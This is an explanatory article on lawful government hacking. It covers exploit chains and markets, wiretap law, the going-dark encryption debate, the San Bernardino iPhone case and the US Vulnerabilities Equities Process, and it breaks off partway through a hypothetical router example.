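# Government hacking and lawful access when AI fixes software flaws

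## How do police and intelligence agencies get into phones and computers?

Lawful hacking is the practice of breaking into a phone, computer or network under legal authority, usually a warrant. Police do it to gather evidence, and intelligence agencies do it to watch foreign governments, armed groups and other targets abroad. Most lawful hacking depends on vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are mistakes in software or hardware that let someone do what the maker did not intend to allow, such as running a program on a phone without its owner's consent. By 2026 AI systems were finding flaws in large numbers and makers were using the results to repair their products, so it is unclear how long agencies can keep relying on flaws to get in.

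### A phone attack that needed three flaws

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages that promised secrets about torture in the country's jails if he followed a link. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which opened the link on a spare iPhone and found that it delivered spyware. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) traced the link to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware called Pegasus to governments.

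An iPhone has several layers of defence, and the attack needed a flaw for each. The first flaw, in the browser, let a web page run the attacker's code, but only inside the browser, which has no access to other apps' messages. The second exposed hidden information about the kernel, the core of the operating system. The third let the code take control of the kernel and so of the whole phone. Pegasus could then switch on the microphone and camera, record WhatsApp calls and follow the owner's movements.

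An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a flaw to gain access, and an exploit chain is several exploits used in sequence. Apple did not know about the three flaws, so they were zero-days, meaning that no fix existed. Apple released a fix, or patch, about two weeks after Mansoor received the messages. From then on, the flaws were known flaws, or n-days, and the chain could work only on iPhones whose owners had not installed the update.

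Chains have since grown longer. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly count of zero-days that attackers used, reports several chains from 2025 with three or more flaws (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Google also found that an iPhone chain called DarkSword used six, according to the security technologist Schneier (2026). Patching one flaw can disable the whole chain until the attacker finds a replacement, so suppliers keep spares. NSO Group reportedly held several zero-day exploits at once and switched between them as patches came out (Atlantic Council, *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*).

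A stockpile is the set of flaws and exploits that an agency holds in secret for later use. Its value depends on that secrecy. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the US exploit research firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) explains that a buyer pays for a zero-day on the assumption that only the buyer and the supplier know of it. Once the flaw becomes public, the buyer can sometimes keep using it because the maker may never patch the version on the target's device, but the risk of discovery is higher. In the US, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs whether an agency may keep a flaw from the maker.

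### The routes to a person's data

The oldest route, interception at the telephone company, does not require a software flaw. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires US carriers to build networks that can be wiretapped. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier that receives a court order or other lawful authorization must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they happen. It must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers on each end of a call, and deliver everything in a form that the agency can receive at its own premises. The carrier must conduct the tap unobtrusively and protect the privacy of communications that the authorization does not cover.

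Congress meant CALEA to preserve a narrow capability for wiretaps while protecting privacy and leaving new technology free to develop, according to a digest of the Act's requirements by 3GPP (2002), a standards body for mobile networks. The Act gives police no power to dictate the design of a network or forbid a feature. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. "Information services", which include electronic messaging, are exempt. The Act (full text on govinfo) lets the Federal Communications Commission treat a service as a carrier if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the Commission used this power to extend the Act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp are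 still not covered. A wiretap on a suspect's mobile line therefore captures ordinary calls and texts in full, but for a Signal message it captures scrambled data and the fact that the phone was in contact with Signal's servers.

Police do not need a software flaw to get data from cloud providers either. Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can serve a warrant on a company such as Google or Microsoft for a customer's stored emails, photographs and files. The company hands over what it can read, which depends on who holds the encryption key. Apple, for instance, can read an ordinary iCloud backup, but since 2022 it has offered a setting that allows only the customer's own devices to decrypt it.

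Encryption hinders both routes. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the messages, so neither the telephone company nor the app's operator can hand over readable copies. Device encryption protects the data stored on a phone with keys tied to the passcode, so someone who removes the memory chip and copies it gets nothing useful. But the owner has to be able to read the messages, so readable copies exist on the device once the owner has unlocked it. Agencies therefore target the device itself. Governments and cryptographers dispute how much access agencies have lost.

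In April 2026, Schneier relayed a report from the news site 404 Media that the FBI had recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after someone had deleted the app. The phone had saved the text of its notifications in its own database, so investigators who had the phone could read the messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Apple issued a patch within days.

Forensic unlocking begins with a seized device. If the owner gives up the passcode, police don't need to exploit a software flaw. Otherwise they usually connect the phone to a specialist tool, which often exploits such flaws to get past the lock. A seized phone kept offline receives no updates, so a flaw can still be used on it long after the maker has released a fix.

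The best public evidence on what these tools do comes from their misuse. In February 2024 Serbian police detained the journalist Slaviša Milanov, who handed over his Android phone switched off, without giving the passcode. Amnesty International's *Serbia* reported forensic traces showing that the authorities unlocked the phone with a product from the Israeli company Cellebrite and then installed spyware on it. Cellebrite replied that it licenses its tools strictly for lawful use, with a warrant or consent. Amnesty's *Cellebrite Zero-Day Exploit Used to Target Phone of Serbian Student Activist* (2025) drew on a Google researcher's work to identify the flaws used to unlock another phone. The flaws were in the software that handles USB connections, which an attacker can reach by cable while the screen is locked. SecurityWeek listed three flaws in that case, all since patched, and reported that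 flaws of this kind could affect more than a billion Android devices.

Remote hacking requires the most capable exploits. The target still has the phone, which is online and may have installed the latest update, so the agency often needs a chain of zero-days. Some chains require the target to tap a link, while "zero-click" chains require no action. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, observed that spyware delivered by a zero-click chain generally does not persist on the phone and leaves few traces. An agency that wants months of access may therefore have to use its exploit repeatedly, risking detection each time. Exploits also work only on particular devices and software versions. The Pegasus documentation that Citizen Lab examined describes a server that checks the phone's model and attacks only if it has a matching chain. But Citizen Lab also found that many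 state campaigns against activists relied on modest technical means and careful deception. If an agency can trick a target into typing a password into a fake login page, it doesn't need a zero-day.

In bulk collection, intelligence agencies copy large amounts of traffic from cables and exchanges, often with help from the companies that run them, and search it later. They do not need a flaw in any particular phone to do this, though an agency without a cooperative company may hack network equipment to get the traffic. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the agency gets mainly metadata, which shows who communicated with whom, when and from where.

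### Where exploits come from

Large intelligence services such as the US National Security Agency employ researchers who find flaws and write exploits. They also buy them from contractors such as Trenchant, the exploit-development arm of the US defence company L3Harris. Trenchant grew out of two smaller firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cited a report that Trenchant had separate teams working on zero-days for Google's Chrome browser and for the iPhone.

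A criminal case involving Trenchant also provides an unusually detailed record of how exploits are sold. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, issued in February 2026, his employer had meant to sell the software only to the US government and select allies. Williams signed written contracts that gave him a first payment for each sale and further periodic payments for support. He admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million. The support payments show that a buyer needs someone to keep an exploit working.

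Brokers buy exploits from independent researchers and sell them to governments or other companies. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in this supply chain, and their opacity as a gap in current policy. According to d'Antoine, customers generally do not specify which exploit they want and cannot inspect one before paying, while sellers know that an exploit loses value every week it stays on the market.

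Commercial spyware firms sell a finished service instead of a single exploit. Their software infects a phone and displays what it collects, so the customer need not employ anyone who can find a flaw. Schneier noted that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has acknowledged using one such product, Graphite. Some governments depend on these firms far more than the US does. Charrier and colleagues at Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and for the first time since they began counting, they attributed more to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Their count includes only detected attacks, so it may well understate how many zero-days the stealthiest agencies use.

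### What exploits cost

Prices are public only when a buyer advertises them. Published offers for phone chains have climbed steeply since 2015, when the broker Zerodium paid $1 million for an iPhone chain like the one used against Mansoor. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, attributed the rise in Android prices partly to better security. In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer a hundredfold. SecurityWeek similarly explained that buyers want whole chains because a single zero-day is seldom enough to break into a modern phone. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected the price lists current in early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Phone makers also bid for chains. In late 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for researchers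 who report a chain to it so that it can fix the flaws.

| Buyer | Date | Target | Published price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | November 2015 | iPhone chain | $1 million | Citizen Lab |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | Android chain | up to $2.5 million | CERT-EU |
| Operation Zero | September 2023 | iPhone or Android chain | up to $20 million | SecurityWeek |
| Apple | November 2025 | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million, over $5 million with bonuses | Apple |
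| Apple | November 2025 | Locked iPhone in hand | up to $500,000 | Apple |
| Crowdfense | Early 2026 | Zero-click iPhone chain | $5–7 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Early 2026 | Zero-click Android chain | $5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Early 2026 | Zero-click Windows chain | $1 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Early 2026 | Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 | TrendAI |

These prices are offers to researchers, and governments may end up paying different amounts. Operation Zero's chief executive said that his competitors probably paid more than their lists showed, though he had an interest in making his own figure look normal. The lists are better evidence of how difficult targets are relative to one another, with a way into a corporate firewall priced at about a fiftieth of a way into an iPhone.

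Brokers pay researchers partly to keep flaws secret. TrendAI, which buys flaws in order to report them to makers, calculates that the broker Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much for a chain of phone flaws as researchers can win at TrendAI's own hacking contests. It attributes such premiums to the broker's customers getting flaws that stay secret and usable. The comparison is rough, because a contest prize also brings publicity and the contests do not require exactly the same kind of chain.

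### Legal authority, and two kinds of user

In the US, police hack under ordinary search warrants. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure determines which judge may issue one, and until December 2016 a judge could generally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. This was a problem when investigators didn't know where a computer was, and the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) noted that the problem had become more pressing as more people anonymised their communications. The amended rule lets a judge authorise a remote search if the suspect has concealed the device's location by technical means, or if an investigation concerns hacked computers in five or more districts. Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, defended the change in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, arguing that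 it created no new power to search because courts already issued warrants for remote searches and the government would still have to show probable cause.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 calls hacking "equipment interference". A minister or, for the police, a chief officer issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it except in urgent cases. The intelligence services can also obtain bulk warrants aimed at targets overseas. Since 2017, section 100b of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure has allowed police with a court order to search a device covertly when investigating an especially serious crime on a statutory list. Section 100a covers the narrower case of reading current messages on the device before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

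Police and intelligence agencies may use the same exploit for different purposes. Police investigate particular crimes, usually with a named suspect, and want evidence that a court will accept. The defence can ask how they got it. In one US prosecution that followed the FBI's 2015 hacking of visitors to a child abuse site, the judge ordered the government to show its exploit code to the defence. The government refused, the judge excluded the evidence, and in 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges rather than reveal the code. Whenever police rely on evidence from an exploit in an open trial, there is some risk that the software's maker will learn how the exploit works and patch the flaw.

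Intelligence agencies seldom have to prove anything in court. They want access that lasts for years without the target suspecting it, and they would often rather lose that access than have it discovered. The Pegasus documentation that Citizen Lab obtained likewise ranks concealment above keeping the spyware running. Intelligence agencies' targets also differ from those of the police. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day use they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers. These usually lack software that would detect an intruder, and one of them can give access to the network of a whole ministry or company. A detective holding a locked phone as evidence can wait until a forensic firm is able to unlock that model, but an intelligence officer who wants to get into a foreign official's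 fully updated phone this week needs a zero-day chain that already works.

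## Were agencies going dark before AI?

"Going dark" is the claim that agencies are losing the practical ability to read data they have legal authority to obtain. FBI directors made this claim for years before AI systems began finding software flaws in large numbers, and the evidence partly supports it. US investigators almost never reported encountering encryption on wiretaps in 2015, but by 2025 they encountered it on about three in ten. Over the same years, they gained location records, cloud backups and other data that earlier detectives never had. Nobody has measured how many investigations fail because of encryption.

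### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of what they intercepted on court-ordered wiretaps, and in the worst case none of it. *Keys Under Doormats*, a paper by fifteen computer scientists who opposed built-in access, cites the forecast. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reprinted the paper in *Counterterrorism, Counterintelligence, and the Challenges of “Going Dark”* (2018), the record of a 2015 hearing.

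The Clinton administration worried that criminals and terrorists would take up programs such as PGP, which anyone could download free and use to encrypt email. It responded with the Clipper chip, The Conversation (2025) recounts, which relied on key escrow, in which a trusted third party would give the government access to the encryption once it showed legal authority. Each transmission from a Clipper device carried a field that led police to the right key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this field. A 16-bit checksum protected it, so a random forgery had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did. The call would stay encrypted, and police could not use the escrowed key to decrypt it.

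Vendors and the public objected too, according to SecurityWeek, and the government abandoned the chip. By 1999 it had also dropped most of its limits on exporting strong encryption, as *Encryption and Globalization* (Swire and Ahmad, 2012) describes. Many computer scientists then expected a flood of end-to-end encrypted tools, but it did not come because PGP was too awkward for most people, according to CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade. The FBI's 1992 forecast thus failed when few people encrypted anything, so its failure is weak evidence about phones and apps that encrypt by default.

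### A warrant that nobody can carry out

In September 2014 Apple announced that iPhones running its new operating system would encrypt stored data by default, with keys that Apple did not hold. Google soon announced default encryption for Android. In October James Comey, then director of the FBI, made the bureau's case in a public speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He said that police could not read some communications as they happened and could not open some of the devices they seized. He denied wanting a secret way in. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) quotes him as saying that the FBI preferred to "use the front door, with clarity and transparency".

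The agencies' best argument is that encryption lets an engineering decision override a judge's decision to allow a search. The judge weighs a suspect's privacy against the needs of an investigation and signs a warrant, but the company can hand over only scrambled data. This happens in every case, however serious the crime and however strong the evidence. Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the intelligence committee, made this point when Comey testified in July 2015. Burr argued that investigators would be equally unable to read the data whether the user was a suspected terrorist, child molester, spy or drug trafficker. He quoted Comey's comparison of encryption to "a safe that can't be cracked".

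Other evidence cannot always replace the content of messages. Comey told Congress in 2015 that Islamic State recruiters found followers on public social media and then moved the conversation to encrypted apps. Metadata can show that a recruiter and a follower exchanged forty messages in a night, but only the text shows whether they were choosing a target. In online grooming and blackmail, the crime is committed through the messages themselves. Katie Noyes, an FBI official, cited the case of Jordan DeMay, a Michigan teenager who killed himself in 2022 after blackmailers threatened to spread an intimate photograph. Access to the messages was crucial for understanding what had happened and identifying other potential victims, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring the online coexistence of human rights & child safety*, which summarises a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Encryption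 did not defeat that investigation, since investigators could read the messages, but the case illustrates what encryption might keep them from learning.

Comey's early examples had the same weakness. Reporters who looked into three of the cases in his 2014 speech found that police had identified the culprits without any evidence from a phone. The public case that agencies were going dark therefore rested more on logic than on documented failures. The claim could still be true, since an agency can rarely show what an unreadable message would have proved.

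### The "golden age of surveillance"

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the best-known reply on the day Comey appeared before Burr's committee. Swire (2015), a law professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group, agreed that agencies had lost specific capabilities because of encryption. But he argued that "massive gains" elsewhere more than made up for the losses, and that agencies were in a "golden age of surveillance".

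The first gain Swire listed was location data. A phone company has to know which cell a phone is in to connect a call, so most people carry a tracking device whose records can place a suspect at a crime scene or support an alibi. The second was information about contacts, because metadata can link a suspect to a whole social network even when police cannot read the messages. The third was the spread of databases, from toll passes to parking garages, that together amount to a dossier on an ordinary person's life. People had sent relatively few text messages twenty years earlier, but by 2010 they were sending more than six trillion a year, and providers could still supply the content of most of them. Swire also accused Comey of ignoring cloud backups.

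Swire was wrong to doubt that end-to-end encryption would spread widely. He reasoned that users who lost their keys would lose their messages. But within a year WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, and the app created and managed the keys itself, so users had almost nothing to remember. Police therefore lost the content of far more conversations than Swire had expected, though his points about location and contacts still held.

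Harvard's Berkman Center brought together security researchers and people with experience in intelligence, and in February 2016 it published a related argument in a report called *Don't Panic*. The report made three predictions. Companies would not encrypt everything, because many of them earn money from advertising or offer features that require them to read users' data. Metadata would mostly stay unencrypted, because networks need it to deliver messages. Televisions, cars, cameras and other connected devices would give agencies new ways to monitor people. The first prediction has held up least well for messaging. Meta, which depends on advertising, has encrypted both WhatsApp and personal chats on Messenger. Much of the case against built-in access still rests on the second prediction. The Internet Society's *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) concedes that encryption limits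 access to some content but stresses how much other data police now have.

Swire and Comey were partly measuring different things. A detective may have ten times as much data as a predecessor in 1995 and still lack a conversation that would prove intent. A long list of unreadable conversations does not show that the detective's cases fail, and it leaves out the crimes that encryption prevents. In late 2024, after allegedly Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies, senior officials from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps. Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed the advice as a departure from what law enforcement had been arguing.

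### Encryption on US wiretaps

The longest public series on encryption comes from the federal courts. A provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires prosecutors to report the number of wiretap orders in which investigators encountered encryption and whether it kept them from obtaining the plain text. The latest edition, the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, covers wiretaps that ended in 2025. Earlier figures come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) and the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*. The table combines state and federal wiretaps.

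| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | at least 4 | The Intercept |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 | Zuckerman Spaeder |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 | U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 | U.S. Courts |

The Intercept used the 2015 figures to argue that encryption was a minor obstacle, which was a fair reading at the time. Encryption turned up in about 0.3% of the 4,148 wiretaps that judges authorised that year. In 2025 it turned up in 30% of 1,735 wiretaps. Even that share is probably too low, because prosecutors had sent in no data on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Leaving those out raises the share to about 37% overall and nearly half for federal wiretaps. The share also rose between 2024 and 2025, even though the number of wiretaps in which encryption turned up fell from 608 to 525, because the total number of wiretaps fell faster.

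These figures show that police now routinely meet encryption during live interception and can seldom undo it, but not how much police lost as a result. A wiretap counts as encrypted even if investigators also heard hundreds of ordinary calls on the same line, and the report does not match encryption to the outcome of each case. The figures can also understate the problem, because a detective who expects a suspect to use only Signal may never apply for a wiretap, and that case will not be counted. This could be one reason wiretaps have become so much rarer, though the U.S. Courts attributed much of the 2025 decline to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a historic backlog of cases the year before.

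The series also covers only part of the problem. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51% of the 2025 applications, so the figures provide little information about terrorism or child abuse. U.S. Courts does not count seized phones, cloud data or wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Outcomes in court would be better evidence. *Going dark?* (2021), a study of Dutch criminal cases, found that prosecutors were about as successful against defendants who had used end-to-end encryption as against those who had not. But a case that collapsed because nobody could read the messages would probably never have reached court, so the study cannot rule out the loss that agencies complain of. Dutch police had also by then obtained millions of messages from encrypted phone services such as Ennetcom and EncroChat, the latter through a hacking operation led by French police. Lawful hacking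 may therefore explain some of the prosecutors' success against users of encryption.

### The FBI's count of locked phones

Comey's successor as FBI director, Christopher Wray, said that in the 2017 fiscal year the bureau had failed to get into 7,775 seized devices that it had legal authority to search, more than half of those it tried. He called this a major public safety issue, and other officials repeated the figure.

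In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI had drawn on three databases and counted many phones more than once. It admitted that programming errors had caused significant over-counting. A slide by Preneel now marks the total as far below 7,800. The FBI promised an audit but does not appear to have published a corrected total.

The episode damaged the bureau's credibility, though a thousand or more unopened phones would still be a real obstacle. Even an accurate total would have been hard to interpret, because nobody could tell from it how many of the phones held evidence that investigators could not get elsewhere, or how many the FBI opened later. In early 2018 police forces began buying GrayKey, a device that could unlock many recent iPhones, so a phone counted as inaccessible one year could be readable the next. The figure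 also left out state and local police, who handle most criminal investigations in the US.

### Five kinds of end-to-end encryption

In July 2026 Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter returned to the subject in *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, which divides the debate into three rounds. The first was the fight over export controls in the 1990s. The second ran from about 2010 to 2015, when services encrypted data on its way to the cloud but cloud providers could still read it. The third is the current dispute over end-to-end encryption.

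According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, end-to-end encryption works in five technically distinct ways, with different consequences for lawful access. A reader of Schneier's blog listed the five from the paper's diagrams. The table shows how each generally works.

| Scenario | How it works | What police could get without the device |
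|---|---|---|
| True end-to-end encryption | Only the users' devices hold readable copies | Metadata |
| Cloud backup | The app encrypts the message, but the phone uploads a copy that a cloud company can read | Content, with a warrant to the cloud company |
| Software as a service | One "end" is a company's server, which decrypts the data to do its work | Content, with a warrant to that company |
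| On-device scanning | Software on the phone checks content before the app encrypts it | Reports of whatever the software looks for |
| Ghost protocol | The provider secretly adds police to a conversation | New messages in that conversation |

Agencies actually lose access in the first scenario. The second and third explain why many people who use an encrypted app still leave readable copies that police can get with a warrant. They best support the paper's claim that end-to-end encryption does not block lawful access in every case. That support is weakening for backups, because WhatsApp, like Apple, now offers a setting that stops the company from reading them. On-device scanning and the ghost protocol support the claim even less, because they help police only if a company builds them, and many security researchers regard both as forms of built-in access.

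Swire and Ahmad conclude that the golden age of surveillance continues and that new government claims "deserve great skepticism". They first put forward this thesis in 2011, so a sceptical reader may want evidence from outside the debate. The distinction between the scenarios is still useful, because a count of "encrypted" wiretaps includes both a suspect whose messages sit in a readable backup and one whose messages exist only on two locked phones. Only in the second case must police get the content from a device or a person.

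### San Bernardino

The dispute peaked over an iPhone that investigators recovered after a shooting in San Bernardino, California. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people there and died in a shootout with police. The phone, an iPhone 5c, belonged to Farook's employer, the county. Apple gave investigators the phone's cloud backups, but the most recent was from about six weeks before the attack. The county, working with the FBI, had also reset the cloud account's password, which prevented the phone from backing itself up again.

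The FBI still needed the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and it might erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. Apple was to write a version of its operating system that would switch off the erasure, remove the added delays and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. The FBI could not do this itself, because an iPhone accepts only system software with Apple's digital signature. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so with this software a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes.

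Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote in an open letter that the software would amount to a master key, which other governments would demand and thieves might steal. Apple's lawyers added that Congress had never given courts the power to force a company to do such work. The Justice Department answered that it wanted help with a single phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. *20/20 Hindsight and Looking Ahead* (Brower and McCray, 2024) describes the wider debate as being about whether government may compel makers to create an "access key" for encrypted messages. The order did not go that far, but both sides understood that prosecutors elsewhere held other locked iPhones.

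On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, the Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant. Azimuth's researchers had started with a flaw in the code that handled accessories plugged into the phone's port, then chained it with other flaws. Senator Dianne Feinstein had earlier put the price of the hack at $900,000.

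The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not exhausted its own options before it went to court. The head of one FBI technical unit knew of a vendor that was close to a solution, but colleagues did not ask his unit for help until shortly before the court filing. The government had told the judge that only Apple could help, but another company then unlocked the phone with an exploit. The FBI found little of value on it, according to press reports.

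### The case for lawful hacking

Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, had already proposed something like this outcome as a policy. *Lawful Hacking*, their 2014 article with Sandy Clark, starts from the observation that all complex software contains flaws, whatever the law requires. They argued that police with a warrant could use an existing flaw to get into one suspect's device without weakening anyone else's product, whereas Congress would add a new weakness to every user's product if it forced makers to build in access.

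The proposal's condition was that police should report each flaw to the software's maker when they find or buy it, even if they plan to use it. The proposal argued that investigators could live with this because patches take time to write and install. An exploit would often keep working for a while after the report, and by the time it stopped, researchers would have found other flaws. The proposal accepted that hacking costs more per suspect than a telephone wiretap, but counted this partly as a safeguard, because police would have reason to save hacking for serious cases.

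Supporters of encryption had another reason to prefer hacking to a mandate. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued in *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020) that banning encryption without a third-party key would make ordinary products less secure and do little to keep such encryption from bad actors. A careful criminal could switch to free software from abroad, but police could still hack the phone or computer it runs on.

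Civil liberties critics object to hacking's effects on its targets and on the market for exploits. A hacked phone can expose years of photographs and act as a microphone in the owner's bedroom, whereas a wiretap captures only the conversations on one line. Police who buy exploits also finance an industry whose other customers have included the governments that targeted Ahmed Mansoor and other activists. And an agency that depends on flaws has a reason to leave them unfixed. The duty to report flaws was meant to remove that reason, but governments did not adopt it as proposed. *No middle ground*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, instead calls targeted hacking with "arsenals of exploits" the only alternative to backdoors and key escrow. Those exploits would be useful only if agencies kept the flaws secret from the software's makers.

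Agencies, for their part, complained that hacking is unreliable. It took the FBI almost four months to open Farook's phone, and Comey said afterwards that the method worked only on a "narrow slice" of iPhones. A county sheriff investigating an overdose can't spend $900,000, as a federal agency can on a terrorism case, and must hope that a forensic company sells a cheaper tool for the phone in question.

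Hacking nevertheless became the working compromise in the US. Congress passed no law requiring access to encrypted devices, companies kept strengthening their products, and agencies with enough money bought or built ways in. This compromise can last only while someone finds usable flaws about as fast as makers remove them. Azimuth's chain reportedly stopped working a month or two after the FBI used it, when a routine update fixed the first flaw it relied on, which no one had reported. Bellovin and colleagues could expect replacements because in 2014 human experts did nearly all the searching and missed many flaws. An agency that followed their rule and reported every flaw would need replacements even sooner.

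## How does a government decide whether to keep a flaw secret?

Bellovin and colleagues wanted police to report every flaw, but the US government decides case by case. The choice is hard because targets use the same software as everyone else. A flaw that lets the National Security Agency (NSA) read a foreign general's iPhone also exists in the iPhones of American officials, nurses and bankers. If the agency tells Apple, Apple can fix all of them, including the general's, but keeping quiet leaves them all open to anyone else who finds, buys or steals the flaw.

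The US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret under rules called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome, such as an operation that depends on the flaw or a network the flaw endangers. Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit before he became White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret when he introduced the rules. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

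### From a classified policy to a public charter

Some of the early pressure to disclose flaws came from inside the NSA, whose hackers considered certain flaws too dangerous to leave unfixed, according to Jason Healey and Michael Daniel in *After the Flood* (2026). The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and classified it. A redacted copy of the original policy, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), became public after a civil liberties group sued. The policy covered flaws found by agencies and their contractors and flaws passed on by companies or foreign allies.

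For several years the process was little used. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the journalist Kim Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that it did so internally (Zetter Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). The public first heard of the VEP in 2014, after researchers found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its claim that the government would have disclosed such a flaw.

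After a group called the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA hacking tools in 2016, technology experts demanded to know how the government chose which flaws to keep secret (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). On 15 November 2017 the Trump administration published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It makes disclosure the default unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

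### From submission to decision

The charter binds federal agencies and their contractors, but not state or local police. An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, which in practice means a zero-day the government learned of after the original process took effect in February 2010. Agencies may use publicly known flaws without review. The charter also excludes misconfigured devices and products designed without any security.

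The agency sends a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict the flaw to an executive secretariat. The secretariat is run by the NSA, which has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret. It has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency that claims a stake has five business days to say whether it agrees with the recommendation. If it objects, the two agencies and the secretariat have seven more business days to look for a compromise before the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

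The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Its members come from ten bodies:

- the Departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA
- the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending

Several members are both hackers and defenders. The NSA protects military networks and breaks into foreign ones, and Homeland Security includes the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. No member represents software makers or the public.

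The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. The vote is final unless an agency with a stake in the flaw contests it, in which case the dispute goes to the committees of the National Security Council in the White House. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it normally tells the maker, within seven business days if possible.

Under the charter, a decision to keep a flaw secret is temporary, and the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses the flaw or someone else makes it public or fixes it. The board conducts a faster review if there is evidence that criminals or a foreign state are already using the flaw. It also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn selected organisations, publish protective advice that does not mention the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means",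 which the charter does not explain.

### How the criteria apply to an invented flaw

The charter lists questions for the board but gives no formula for combining the answers. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a router that small organisations use. There are two million of these routers worldwide, including 300,000 in the US, some of them in clinics and water utilities. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the router's login page over the internet take control without a password. The NSA wants to use it against a trading company that buys missile parts for a hostile state.

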